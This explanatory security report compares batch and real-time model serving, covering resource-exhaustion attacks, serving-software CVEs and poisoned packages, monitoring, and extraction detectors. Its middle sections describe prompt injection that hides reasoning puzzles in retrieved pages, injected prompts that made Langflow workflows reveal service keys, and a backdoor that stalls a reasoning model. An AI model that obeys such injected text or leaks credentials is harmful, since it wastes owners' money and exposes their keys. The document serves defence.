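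Deadlines can make this worse. Suppose callers give up after two seconds and try again. Under the same assumptions, the share of requests that take longer than t seconds is e^(−(μ−λ)t). With 5 arrivals a second, almost none take more than two seconds. With 9, about 13.5 per cent do, and if each of those callers sends one more request, arrivals increase by about 1.2 a second to 10.2. The server can't keep up with that, so the honest callers' retries turn a slowdown into an outage, especially if the server keeps working on requests whose callers have left.

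The same attack would barely slow a nightly job with the same capacity. Four requests a second for ten minutes would add 2,400 records, and the job would take four minutes longer. The attacker could do real damage only by adding so many records that staff didn't have their list by nine.

The formula also treats the attacker's requests as taking no longer to process than anyone else's. If he found an input that took 10 seconds to process, it would use as much server time as 100 ordinary requests. Sending one such input every 20 seconds would use half the server's capacity, and 5 requests a second from honest callers already use the other half.

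### Inputs that consume computation

An attacker has few ways to make the lender's model do extra work on a single request. A logistic regression does the same amount of arithmetic for every application, and a decision tree has only a limited number of splits to check, so overloading either one usually takes many requests. Other models do more work for some inputs than for others. *ReasoningBomb* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mentions an early attack of this type called sponge examples, which are inputs researchers designed to increase the computation in older kinds of neural network. Researchers have also attacked early-exit models, which normally save time by stopping once their confidence is high enough, with inputs that kept them running.

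Recent work has turned to reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. The number of steps depends on the input, so a hard puzzle can take thousands of tokens even if the final answer is one word.

*OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) hid such puzzles in material that a model reads on a user's behalf. For instance, a user asks a chatbot a simple question, and the chatbot looks up a web page that contains a logic problem and an instruction to solve it without mentioning it. The model solves the problem and answers the user's question correctly, with no sign of the extra work. The hidden puzzles increased the number of reasoning tokens by a factor of up to 46 on SQuAD, a standard set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and by a factor of up to 17 when placed in files that coding agents read.

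The puzzles that use the most tokens aren't the ones people find hardest. Three reasoning models used about 21,000 tokens on average for a sudoku but only about 8,900 for problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Kumar and colleagues give a price of $270 per million output tokens for GPT-5.5 Pro, one of the most expensive models, so 21,000 extra tokens would cost $5.67 per question. The company that runs the chatbot pays for these extra tokens when the user pays a flat fee or nothing, as is often the case.

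Liu and colleagues trained a language model to write short puzzles that an attacker can send as prompts to make other models reason for as long as possible. The shortest prompts averaged 60 tokens and led to answers of about 17,100 tokens, roughly 287 times as long. Prompts limited to 256 tokens led to answers averaging about 24,700 tokens from Claude 4.5, 21,600 from Gemini 3 and 6,800 from GPT-5. On another model, filters that checked both the prompt and the start of the answer caught only 1.6 per cent of the attacks.

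An attacker who refines such prompts by testing them on the live service has to wait longer for each result as the prompts improve. In one test, the time per query rose from 23 to 191 seconds over seven increasingly strong prompts. Liu and colleagues avoided this wait by training a small program to predict the length of the answer from an open model's internal values. Each prediction took about 0.2 milliseconds. The live service's speed therefore didn't help them develop the attack, whereas it did help the searches for a false loan application. They needed a live service only because other people would be waiting for answers from it.

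To measure the effect on those people, they simulated a server with eight graphics processors that handled requests one at a time, in order of arrival. They replaced 10 per cent of the honest requests with malicious ones and repeated the test with different limits on answer length.

| Maximum answer length, in tokens | Share of computing time used by the attack | Honest requests completed per minute, before and during the attack |
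|---|---|---|
| About 4,000 | 27.4% | 9.65 → 6.90 |
| About 8,000 | 43.0% | 8.69 → 5.73 |
| About 16,000 | 57.2% | 7.89 → 4.36 |
| About 32,000 | 64.3% | 8.52 → 4.28 |

At the highest limit in the table, malicious requests made up 1 per cent of the total but used 20.7 per cent of the computing time. Lowering the limit only partly solves the problem, because even at 4,000 tokens the attack cut throughput for honest users by 28.5 per cent, and a limit that low would cut off many legitimate answers to difficult questions.

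The simulation probably overstates the damage to a service that people use for hard problems. The ordinary requests in the simulation were short factual questions, which took about 1,200 tokens on average across the models in the study. Problems from a mathematics competition took about 11,900, two thirds as many as the malicious prompts. A popular service for mathematics students might therefore already have enough capacity for answers of this length, but its operator would find it very hard to tell a student from an attacker. Real servers also process several requests at once, so one long answer doesn't block every request behind it, although it still uses memory and processor time.

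An attacker who can alter the model can make it run for longer without clever prompts. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a backdoor that keeps a model reasoning until it reaches its limit of 4,000 tokens. As with the batching backdoors, the attacker first has to get the altered model into the service.

The nightly version of a language-model service is exposed to these inputs too. If the shop's complaints job read an email with a hidden sudoku, it would generate the same extra tokens at the same price. Nobody would be waiting behind that email, though, and the job could set aside any complaint that took more than a minute and finish the others first. A live assistant can also stop a long answer, but then a customer who asked a difficult question gets no reply.

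### From an outage to a bill

Cloud platforms can start more machines when traffic rises and shut them down when it falls. This automatic scaling is a common way to keep a live service within its latency budget, but during an attack the owner also pays for the machines that handle the attacker's requests.

Suppose a machine costs $3 an hour and can finish 10 requests a second. When scaling is on, the platform adds machines so that each receives no more than 5. Honest callers send 5 requests a second, so one machine is enough. An attacker then sends 45 a second for ten hours. Without scaling, the machine can handle at most a fifth of the traffic and the service is practically unusable, but the bill stays at $30. With scaling, the platform runs ten machines and the average response time stays at about 200 milliseconds, except for the few minutes when new machines are starting. The bill is $300.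 If the model needs machines that cost $30 an hour, as a large language model might, the bill is $3,000, of which $2,700 is due to the attack.

The same 1.62 million requests would have taken the nightly job 45 machine-hours and cost $135 on the cheaper machines. The job can run its machines at full capacity because it doesn't need spare capacity to keep waits short. More importantly, the records sit in storage until one in the morning, so someone who expects 5,000 applications and finds more than a million can delete them before spending anything on scoring. The endpoint's owner has already paid for each request by the time it appears in the totals.

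The owner can limit the bill by setting a maximum number of machines. In the example, a limit of four would keep the cost at $120, but four machines can finish only 40 requests a second when 50 are arriving, so the queue would grow and callers would time out. The limit therefore determines how large the bill can grow before service fails. To prevent both a large bill and an outage, the owner also needs a way to reject the attacker's requests and keep the honest ones.

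Computation-heavy prompts make scaling even less economical. In the simulation by Liu and colleagues, 10 per cent malicious traffic halved the number of honest requests that the server completed. Restoring the original number would take about twice as many servers and cost about twice as much, although the increase in traffic would hardly stand out on a busy day. If the platform adds machines according to the number of requests, it may not react to a few very long ones, and the service slows down. If it goes by how busy the machines are, it adds more and the owner pays for them.

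When a company pays a provider for each token, the provider supplies the computing capacity, so an attack may raise the monthly bill without visibly slowing the service. *Persistent Billable State* (2026) describes one way to do this. An AI agent often calls outside tools, such as a weather service, and adds the returned text to the conversation. The model rereads the conversation at every later step, and the provider charges for that input each time. If a malicious tool returns 10,000 unnecessary tokens and the agent takes 20 more steps, the company pays for 200,000 extra input tokens, though it may get a discount for text the provider has cached. The attacker needs to control a tool the agent uses but doesn't need an account with the company. An agent that runs as a nightly batch job would incur the same charges if it called the same tool.

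When callers pay for their own tokens, an attacker who sends expensive prompts mostly wastes their own money, unless they use a stolen credential. But the lender's quote tool and the shop's assistant are free to the public, so their owners pay for every request. Apart from extortion, an attacker gains little from running up someone else's bill, and a competitor or a person with a grudge has more reason to do it than an ordinary fraudster.

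## Weaknesses in the serving software and its credentials

An intruder who breaks into the software around a model can steal keys and customer data and use the computing power. This is more profitable than inflating the owner's bill, and it requires no knowledge of machine learning.

### What a live service adds to the network

Suppose the machines that ran the lender's nightly job accepted no incoming connections and exchanged data only with the lender's own storage. An outsider could get data into the job through the web form but couldn't connect to any program on its machines. The live service needs several programs that run continuously and wait for requests.

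| Component | What it holds | What an intruder gains |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Callers' credentials, and often keys to other companies' models | The ability to pose as a caller or to use those models at the owner's expense |
| Model server | The model's weights and the requests in progress | A complete copy of the model, and control over its scores |
| Live feature lookup | A credential for reading customer records | Repayment histories and other personal data |
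| Connection to the model registry, the store of approved model versions | A credential for fetching versions, and sometimes for adding them | The stored models, and perhaps the chance to replace one |
| Monitoring exporter, a program that publishes measurements of the server | Hardware details and usage figures | A map of the system, and sometimes a way to slow or crash it |

Most of these assets existed before the switch. The scoring script already had the weights and could read every applicant's repayment record. After the switch, programs that accept traffic from other machines hold these assets all day.

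The feature lookup needs particular care because a credential that works for any customer lets an intruder request every customer's record in turn, even if the lender limits each request to one record. At 1,000 records a second, an intruder would have the credit data of a million people in about 17 minutes.

A registry credential with write access may be the most dangerous. An intruder could use it to replace the lender's model with one containing a backdoor, such as one that mixes callers' data within a batch. If the nightly job loaded its model from the same registry, it would run the altered version too.

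### The break-in at a LiteLLM gateway

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that lets a company's applications reach several providers' language models through one address. If the shop with the refund assistant used it, the gateway would store the keys the providers issued to the shop and give the shop's teams "virtual keys" that work only through the gateway.

Gund and Maniath (2026), in *When AI infrastructure becomes the target*, describe an intrusion into such a gateway that Microsoft investigated. The attacker probably combined two flaws, which have numbers in CVE, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. CVE-2026-42271 let a logged-in user make LiteLLM run any command, through a feature meant for testing connections to outside tools. CVE-2026-48710, a flaw in the web library Starlette, could let someone skip the login. According to Microsoft, the attack then went through six stages:

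1. The attacker read the gateway's environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts. They included provider keys, the gateway's master key and the address and password of its database.
2. He downloaded a program disguised as an ordinary system service and ran it.
3. The program checked what privileges it had and whether other criminals were already mining cryptocurrency on the machine.
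4. He prepared the processor for mining and deleted his rivals' scheduled tasks.
5. With the database password from the first stage, he copied the stored model settings and virtual keys.
6. He added his own login key to a service account and hid programs that restarted themselves, so that he could come back.

The shop could end the mining by deleting the machine, but the stolen provider keys would work from anywhere until it revoked them.

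An isolated batch job would have been safe from this attack because it has no login page or test feature for an outsider to call. To use an outside model, it would still have needed a provider key and at least one outgoing connection. If it sent its requests through the shared gateway, the attacker would have found its key there with the others.

Batch scoring also needs supporting software, which can be just as exposed. Another of Microsoft's cases involved Kestra, a tool for scheduling and running workflows, including jobs like the lender's. The attacker probably used a flaw that let him skip the login. He then created a workflow, which Kestra ran. The workflow searched the settings of other programs on the machine for passwords and started mining. A company could keep its scoring machines off the internet and still lose control of them through the web page where its engineers schedule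 the job.

Keeping a gateway on a private network doesn't protect it from everyone either. ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* reports two more flaws, found by the security company Check Point. One let any user, even one with read-only access, take over the gateway. The other let any user redirect the gateway's requests to their own server, which then received the provider's key. An employee, or a thief with one employee's password, could have exploited either flaw.

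### The forged requests through MLflow

MLflow is an open-source platform that records experiments and stores model versions. Engineers can set up a webhook, which notifies another program when something changes in MLflow's registry, such as the approval of a new version, by sending a message to a web address they choose. MLflow also has a function that sends a test message to that address.

The flaw CVE-2026-64849 was in that test. MLflow checked that the address was acceptable, but NVD's *CVE-2026-64849 Detail* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, explains that it checked only the original address. If the server there redirected the message elsewhere, MLflow followed without checking again. An attack could go like this:

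1. The attacker sets up a harmless-looking web server and registers its address as a webhook. The default MLflow server doesn't ask him to log in.
2. He requests a test, and MLflow approves the address.
3. His server answers with a redirect to the cloud provider's metadata service, which gives programs on a machine temporary credentials for the cloud account. Outsiders can't reach this service, but MLflow can.
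4. MLflow fetches the reply and passes it back to him.

This is called server-side request forgery because the attacker makes a trusted server send requests for him. The permissions the lender gave the machine determine what he can do with the credentials. If the machine can read the bucket where the lender keeps its loan records, the attacker can too.

The lender's isolated scoring job would not have been open to this attack. But the lender could well have been running an MLflow server for years to track its batch models, and anyone who could reach that server could have exploited the flaw. Moving to a real-time endpoint increases the exposure if engineers open the registry to more of the network so that live model servers can fetch new versions.

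MLflow's developers had tried to prevent such forgery in version 3.10.0. SecurityWeek's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* says attackers could bypass that protection, and version 3.15.0 fixed the bypass. In October, the security-testing service Pentest-Tools listed two new flaws under the heading *MLflow <3.17.0*. One is another request forgery that needs no login, and the other can let an attacker run his own code. A lender that updated to 3.15.0 in August but hasn't updated since would be vulnerable again.

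### The crash through Nvidia's monitoring tool

Nvidia's DCGM Exporter publishes the temperature, memory use and workload of a server's graphics processors (GPUs) at a web address, where other monitoring software collects the readings. Until version 4.8.2, the same address could also offer functions for debugging the exporter. Some of these functions keep a request open for as long as the caller specifies.

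An attacker can exploit CVE-2026-47483 without logging in, by sending the GPU monitoring exporter many requests at once and asking for each to stay open for a long time. The exporter's memory use grows until it crashes, and the owner can no longer see what the GPUs are doing. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) adds that the load could also slow other programs on the server, including a live model. Unlike someone flooding the model with requests, this attacker never contacts the model, so a limit on loan applications would have no effect.

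The security company Lava, which found the flaw, reproduced it with Nvidia's unmodified official package. Lava had first assumed that careless operators had switched on the debugging functions. About a quarter of the exposed servers in its scans offered these functions.

A batch job on GPUs could run the same exporter. If its machines run for half an hour a night, an attacker has little time to find them, and a crash would mostly mean losing that night's measurements. If the machines stay on for a live service, an attacker can try at any hour. The lender's logistic regression doesn't need GPUs, so this flaw wouldn't affect it in batch or in real time.

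AMD acknowledged that its exporter also had a flaw, which could let an outsider change a GPU's configuration. It argued that modern data centres usually have firewalls and other network controls that greatly reduce the practical risk. But Lava found exposed Nvidia exporters at nearly 300 organisations, so an owner should check that those controls are in place.

### How one error spreads

Request forgery has appeared in at least four other AI tools. The Hacker News' *Chainlit AI Framework Flaws Enable Data Theft* (2026) describes it in Chainlit, which developers use to build chatbots, and in Microsoft's MarkItDown server, which converts documents for language models. The Check Point flaw that redirected LiteLLM's requests was also request forgery. LMDeploy, a model server that accepts links to images, had the same kind of flaw. BeyondMachines' *LMDeploy AI Inference Engine Exploited Hours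 After SSRF Disclosure* reports that anyone could send it a link to an internal address without logging in.

These programs all fetch content from an address that a user supplies, and different developers made much the same mistake in checking it. The mistake can affect batch scoring too. If a nightly job had internet access and read image links from a table, the vulnerable code in LMDeploy would fetch a forbidden address just as it does in a live service. But the attacker might never see the reply, because the job saves its results to storage instead of returning them.

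An error in one library can also affect the many programs that contain it. The attacker at the LiteLLM gateway could probably skip the login because of a mistake in Starlette, a library that other developers maintain. The lender may not know which libraries its gateway contains, and updating the gateway protects the lender only if the update includes the corrected library.

Another common weakness in model servers is the way their processes exchange data. To send an object such as a list of scores, a program converts it into bytes, and the receiving process rebuilds it. Some formats allow the bytes to include instructions that run during rebuilding, so a process that accepts bytes from a stranger may run the stranger's code. Eventus Security describes this type of error in the messaging component of TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's software for running language models. The new MLflow flaw that lets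 an attacker run code also comes from rebuilding objects unsafely. A batch job spread over several machines may use the same messaging code, but an outsider can exploit the weakness only if they can reach the channel between those machines.

### Poisoned updates

An isolated batch job has no advantage over a real-time endpoint when malicious code arrives in an update. On 21 October 2026, attackers published a version of LiteLLM that stole credentials. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the malicious code ran whenever Python started on an affected machine, even if nothing used LiteLLM.

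The malicious version was on PyPI, the main public source of Python packages, from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. A batch job that installs the latest versions of its packages each time it starts would have missed it by many hours if it started at 1 a.m. in London. If the job started at 1 a.m. in Auckland, which was noon UTC, it would have installed the malicious version and run its code with the scoring script's permission to read everyone's records. A live server set up a month earlier would have been safe until engineers updated it. A job that installed the malicious version would have kept its credentials from the thieves only if it couldn't send data to the internet, and such a job would have to get its packages from the company's own store.

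The attack seems to have started with a live gateway that LiteLLM's developers ran on the public internet. The developers suspect, but haven't confirmed, that the attacker got in through a vulnerability for which a patch had recently become available. They believe the attacker then found access tokens in the gateway's logs. The attacker used the tokens to publish the malicious version from three engineers' accounts. An exposed gateway at one company can therefore endanger batch jobs at another.

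It was also the second such attack of the year. According to ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*, other malicious versions of LiteLLM collected passwords and cloud credentials in March, apparently after attackers compromised Trivy, a security scanner. The security company Hudson Rock later linked data stolen in that attack to 2,488 corporate domains.

### What internet scans can show

Several companies have counted AI services that anyone on the internet can reach. Their results sound alarming, but they measure different things.

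| Who counted | What the company sells | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mysterium VPN | Private internet connections | Exposed AI endpoints | 36,769, of which 2% had an HTTP authentication gate |
| Intruder | Scanning for exposed systems | Ollama servers that listed a model | Over 5,200, of which 31% answered a prompt |
| Lava | Security for AI infrastructure | Servers with an exposed DCGM Exporter | Over 2,000, with more than 12,000 GPUs |

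Paganini (2026) reports the Mysterium figures in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*. With an HTTP authentication gate, the web server requires a credential before it responds. Some programs instead show everyone a login page and check the password afterwards, so the other 98 per cent weren't necessarily open to all.

In an article contributed to The Hacker News, Intruder says it searched certificate transparency logs, which are public records of the certificates websites use for encryption, and found about 2 million hosts. It then sent "Hello" to every server that ran Ollama, a program for using language models on one's own hardware, and listed a connected model. About 1,600 responded. A response is stronger evidence of exposure than an open port because it shows that a stranger can use the model. Intruder also examined the software and found that many projects leave authentication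 off by default.

Lava scanned four times between March and May 2026. The exporter shows how busy a GPU is, but not whether it is training a model, running a nightly job or answering live requests. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* notes that nearly 60 per cent of the GPUs were idle when Lava scanned them, and that Lava doesn't consider this representative of the industry.

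These counts don't measure how likely a lender is to be attacked after switching to an endpoint. Estimating that would require following a group of companies that had switched and recording how many had a break-in. Scans also pick up hobbyists' home computers, forgotten test machines and decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. Ollama is popular with people who run models at home, and Lava's sample included consumer graphics cards. The companies that publish the counts often sell protection against what they found, which gives them a reason to choose the largest number. Still, the scans show that thousands of owners have left such services open, many probably by accident.

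Moving from batch jobs to a real-time endpoint doesn't change the risk from exposed server-management controllers, the small computers inside servers that can restart the machine or replace its basic software. In July, Lava found 36,872 of these controllers on the public internet. According to Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026), 24,650 of them gave out data that an attacker could use to guess the password on his own hardware.

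### What intruders do with their access

Many attackers look for credentials first, because one machine's credentials can give access to a whole cloud account. The Hacker News' *New NadMesh Botnet Hunts Exposed AI Services for Cloud Keys* (2026) describes a network of infected machines that searches for Ollama and other AI services and copies any cloud keys it finds. The operator's control panel listed 3,811 unique Amazon keys, but other figures on the panel contradict each other, so there is little reason to trust that count. Over half of the attack traffic recorded by the researchers' sensors targeted Docker and Jenkins, general tools for running and building software that a batch team is as likely to use as a team running a real-time endpoint.

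Intruders can also use a language model to steal credentials. In June, an attacker exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI workflows, that let any logged-in user run other users' workflows. Help Net Security's *Attackers using Langflow flaw for credential harvesting (CVE-2026-55255)* (2026) reports that the attacker used prompt injection, adding a prompt that told the workflows to reveal their service keys.

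Cryptocurrency mining is cruder, but attackers can profit from it without finding a buyer for stolen data. Lumen, a network company, tracked a campaign that infected more than 3,400 servers, most of which appeared to run vulnerable AI software such as LiteLLM or Ollama, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say*. The miners in Microsoft's cases used ordinary processors, so a lender isn't safe just because it has no GPUs. Mining can slow a live server as much as a flood of requests would, while on a batch machine it mainly makes the job take longer.

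A cryptomining alert can be the first visible sign of a more serious problem. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in June the security company Darktrace detected cryptomining on a LiteLLM gateway that also had permission to use Amazon's AI service. The next day, someone tried to use the gateway owner's cloud credentials. SecurityBuzz's *Cryptomining on AI Gateway Shows Cloud Risks Moving Into AI Stack* says Darktrace couldn't confirm that the two events were connected, but an owner who had only removed the miner might have missed the attempt to use the credentials.

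There is a market for stolen provider keys. In early 2025, Dark Reading's *LLM Hijackers Quickly Incorporate DeepSeek API Keys* described proxies that give many users access to language models through a pool of stolen accounts. One proxy held 55 DeepSeek keys. Spreading the use over many accounts makes the theft hard to notice. If its users consumed $1,000 worth of answers a day, each victim's daily bill would rise by only about $18. The shop could lose a key from a nightly job in the same way, but unexpected use is easier to recognise when the key should be idle for 23 hours a day.

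### From disclosure to attack

Attackers can start exploiting a flaw within hours of its disclosure. The first attempt to exploit the LMDeploy flaw came 12 hours and 31 minutes after it was published on GitHub, according to the growthyweb blog post *LMDeploy Flaw Exploited Just Hours After Going Public* (2026), which attributes the timing to the security company Sysdig. BeyondMachines also puts the gap at under 13 hours. For the MLflow flaw, SecurityWeek cites watchTowr, which sells monitoring of exposed systems, as saying that attacks began within hours of the flaw receiving its CVE number.

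Both observations come from honeypots, the decoys researchers use to record attacks. Cyber Daily confirms this for watchTowr's evidence on MLflow. A honeypot shows when someone tried an attack, but not how many real companies the attacker reached. These cases also drew attention because the attacks came quickly, so they don't show the typical delay before an attack. On the day Nvidia announced the DCGM Exporter flaw, OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-47483* (2026) recorded no known exploitation.

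Official warnings come later than the first attempted attacks. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to use. MITRE's *CVE-2026-64849* (2026) shows that CISA added the MLflow flaw on 19 August, two days after publication, and gave federal agencies two weeks to install the fix. Sysdig saw attackers using the Langflow flaw on 25 June, but CISA listed it only on 7 July, with a deadline three days later. A lender that waits for CISA's list may therefore act more than a week late.

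Many owners install fixes much more slowly than that. LiteLLM's developers fixed the command flaw in April. The mining campaign began scanning widely in May and was still infecting new servers when Lumen published its findings. A company that installs updates once a month leaves a newly announced flaw open for about 15 days on average.

The nightly job is easier to keep up to date. It starts new machines each night, so engineers can replace the software during the 23 hours when nothing is running and test it before the next job. On a live service, they have to replace some servers while others keep answering requests, and a faulty update can turn applicants away immediately. That gives engineers a reason to delay an update when delay is most dangerous.

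## Monitoring a live endpoint

The nightly job's idle hours gave the lender time to check the results before anyone acted on them. At the endpoint, most monitoring happens while loans are already going out, so it can stop an attack in progress but usually can't prevent the first losses.

### Checks on a finished batch

Data engineers use a routine called write-audit-publish, which holds results in a staging area until a program has checked them. lakeFS, a data-software company, credits a 2017 talk about Netflix with popularising it. Google also checks incoming data before training a model on them. According to ACM Queue's *The Morning Paper*, one component computes statistics for each new batch and another compares the batch with a schema, a description of what every field should contain. If something looks wrong, the system alerts an engineer. Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019) argue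 in *Data Validation for Machine Learning* that errors in the input can cancel out any gain in speed or accuracy.

The lender could run the same checks on the day's applications before scoring them. It might stop the job if there were 9,000 rows instead of about 5,000, if a third of them lacked an employer, or if the median income had doubled overnight. After scoring, it could check the number of approvals, and staff would still look at the list.

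An endpoint can't judge a rate or a distribution until it has collected enough applications. Suppose the lender normally approves 40 per cent. By chance alone, the approval rate among n applications typically differs from this by about

√(0.4 × 0.6 / n)

That is 0.7 percentage points for a night's 5,000 applications, 1.4 points for the 1,250 that arrive in six hours, and 3.4 points for the 208 that arrive in one hour. To avoid constant false alarms, the lender might react only to changes three times as large, or about 2, 4 and 10 points. It can then detect a big change within an hour, but a small one only after lending for most of a day.

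### Four layers of monitoring

The lender can monitor an endpoint at four points between the arrival of a request and the payment of a loan.

| Layer | What the lender can watch | What this can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests and identities | Attempts per account, device and network address | Fast probing, floods, use of a stolen credential | One well-prepared false application, or attempts spread over many accounts |
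| Features | The distribution of each answer and each looked-up value | A cluster of false incomes, a broken feature lookup | Lies within the usual range |
| Model outputs | The distribution of scores, and the share close to the cut-off | A search around the cut-off, a faulty or replaced model | False applications that score like those of good borrowers |
| Business decisions | Approvals, sums paid out, missed payments | Losses, whichever method the attacker used | Copying of the model, which needn't change any decision, and small attacks |

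Almeida considers monitoring features and business decisions the minimum. He also suggests tracking processor load, response times, accuracy and train-serve skew, a mismatch between the features a model learned from and those it receives live. Before any of this, he wants teams to find out which features matter most, which ones users control, and in which direction each moves the score. Attackers will push features in the direction that benefits them, so the lender should worry more about a sudden rise in stated incomes than about a fall. Almeida also recommends special monitoring for particularly dangerous values.

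Averages can hide an attack, so he recommends charting the 1st, 10th, 90th and 99th percentiles too. Suppose the average stated income is 32,000 and only 1 per cent of applicants state more than 75,000. Then 2 per cent of applicants start claiming exactly 90,000. The average rises by less than 4 per cent, which could easily be chance, but the 99th percentile jumps from 75,000 to 90,000.

Almeida advises monitoring what users typed separately from the features computed from it. If the lender's software sorts incomes into bands and one band starts at 40,000, a chart of the feature shows only that more applicants are in that band. A chart of the raw answers might show dozens of people claiming 40,001.

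An attack may also affect only one group of users, so he suggests separate charts for segments such as browser and phone users. If 5 per cent of the lender's applications come through a partner's website and the approval rate there doubles from 40 to 80 per cent, the overall rate rises by only 2 points.

Decisions can change even when the average score barely does. Almeida illustrates this with a fictitious car insurer whose rate of accepted claims suddenly peaks while the average score stays the same. At the lender, 50 applicants could lie to lower their estimated probability of default from 0.11 to 0.09, below the cut-off of 0.10. Among 1,250 applications, this would reduce the average score by 0.0008 but raise approvals from 500 to 550.

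### The cost of a six-hour window

Almeida thinks attackers who find a weakness exploit it quickly, before the owner can react, so he recommends alerts for sudden changes. He would base them on business decisions, because alerts on every odd feature or score would produce so many false alarms that people would stop paying attention. In his example, an alert goes off if the rate of denied card purchases over the last six hours is more than 20 per cent below the rate in the same six hours a week earlier. Comparing with the previous week allows for regular patterns, such as people shopping more on Saturdays.

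How well the alert works depends on the kind of attack. Suppose a bank handles 10,000 purchases in six hours and normally denies 200. If fraudsters learn how to get more than 40 of those 200 through, the alert goes off. But if they add new fraudulent purchases that the model approves, the number of denials stays at 200, and the denial rate falls only because the total grows. They could add 2,500 such purchases without setting off the alert. A slow attack can also go undetected. If the denial rate fell by 10 per cent every week, the alert would not go off, although after ten weeks the rate would be 65 per cent lower. A second comparison, with a fixed period several months earlier, would reveal the decline.

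Suppose a fraudster gets one bad loan of $2,000 every ten minutes. In six hours he collects 36 loans, or $72,000, before the first full window of his attack closes. The lender could recalculate the rate every few minutes instead of waiting for the window to close, which would help against a large attack. But this attack raises the approval rate only from 40 to 41.7 per cent, so an alert set at a 20 per cent rise would not go off. The fraudster would have to add about 193 false approvals in six hours, worth $386,000, to trigger it.

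A narrower measure, such as the number of loans paid into bank accounts opened within the past month, could work much better. If the lender normally makes about five such loans in six hours, and the fraudster uses new accounts, his 36 loans would be obvious.

With the nightly job, the same fraudster could have submitted 144 false applications in a day, requesting $288,000 in total, and the lender would still have had all the money when staff opened the list at nine. Staff might not have spotted him, because the list would have contained more than 2,100 proposed approvals, and spending a minute on each would take about 36 hours. But they could have sorted the list by employer or bank account and held back a suspicious group.

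The lender can restore some of this scrutiny by having staff review a random sample of approvals after payment. If they check 50 a day and 144 of that day's 2,144 approvals are false, the sample has a 97 per cent chance of including at least one false approval. Staff would still have to recognise it, and the lender would already have lost the money paid out on that day's false approvals, but it might stop the attack within a week.

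### When outcomes arrive months later

The figures can also change without an attack because of drift, a gradual change in the people who apply or in how their features relate to repayment. If more students start applying, the lender can see it straight away in the distributions of age and income. If a large factory closes and its former workers struggle to repay existing loans, the lender can see the problem only in the missed payments, because the workers' features and scores were normal when they applied.

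Loan outcomes take time to arrive. Suppose a lender counts a borrower as in default after three missed monthly payments. For a loan paid out on 1 January, with the first payment due on 1 February, the earliest possible default is on 1 April, and many borrowers will default much later. Until those outcomes are known, the lender can't tell how accurate its model was in January.

The share of borrowers who miss their first payment is a useful early sign of fraud. Someone who never intended to repay will usually miss it, while an honest borrower in difficulty often makes the first few payments. This measure wouldn't detect a fraudster who repays small loans promptly to poison the next version of the model, because he would look like an excellent customer.

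The lender also sees repayment outcomes only for approved applicants, so this data won't show if the model starts wrongly refusing good borrowers. The lender could detect such errors by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, at the cost of some bad loans.

Both versions of the lender's system have these problems, because borrowers take just as long to repay after an instant decision. But the switch removes the reviewers, who might have noticed in January that many applicants worked at a struggling factory.

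### Comparing each query with earlier ones

Attackers who search for inputs that produce a false answer, or who try to copy a model, often send queries that resemble each other in unusual ways. Several detectors check for this pattern and can raise an alarm before the attack does damage that would show up in business decisions.

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) describes a monitor designed to detect model extraction. To save memory, it stores only some of each client's queries. It measures how far each new query is from the most similar stored query from the same client that received the same prediction. For ordinary queries, these distances roughly follow a normal distribution. An extraction program that creates inputs by changing other inputs in fixed-size steps produces the same few distances repeatedly. Once a client has more than 100 recorded distances, PRADA computes a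 statistic between 0 and 1 for how well they fit a normal distribution, and raises an alarm if the statistic falls below a threshold.

On a model that recognises handwritten digits, PRADA detected two attacks after 120 to 140 queries and a third after 5,560, with no false alarms. The third attack began with thousands of random inputs, which looked normal. On a model for traffic signs, PRADA missed one of four attacks at the threshold that gave no false alarms. A higher threshold caught that attack after 440 queries but also produced many false alarms when a client sent successive pictures of the same sign, as a self-driving car would.

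PRADA's effectiveness also depends on how the attacker chooses queries. *D-ADD* (2025) found it unsuitable against several other extraction attacks, including one that sends ordinary images from an unrelated collection. PRADA would not help the lender if a business partner could see exact scores, because the partner could solve for all the weights of the logistic regression with 21 queries, and PRADA needs 100 before it can detect an attack.

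Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, tackled evasion of image models. An evasion attack tries many slightly altered versions of one picture, and Blacklight recognises them as near-copies in these steps:

1. It rounds the colour values of every pixel coarsely, so that tiny changes disappear.
2. It slides a window along the picture and turns each run of 20 or 50 values into a hash, a code that doesn't reveal the original values. A secret number goes into the calculation so that an attacker can't predict the codes.
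3. It keeps 50 of these hashes as the picture's fingerprint.
4. It compares the fingerprint with those of all earlier queries, whoever sent them, and flags the picture if it shares more than 25 hashes with any of them.

Li and colleagues tested the Blacklight detector with five attacks on four image models. It detected every attack, usually within 2 to 7 queries, although the Boundary Attack took 19 to 48. Blacklight flagged fewer than 0.1 per cent of ordinary images. When it rejected every query it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

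The Blacklight detector can't store queries indefinitely, so Li and colleagues suggest clearing its memory every day or so. They tested attackers who stopped at each rejection and resumed after the next reset. The fastest attack, HopSkipJump, needed 1,092 resets on average, or about three years with daily resets. In that test, Blacklight slowed an attacker at a live endpoint to roughly the pace of a nightly batch job.

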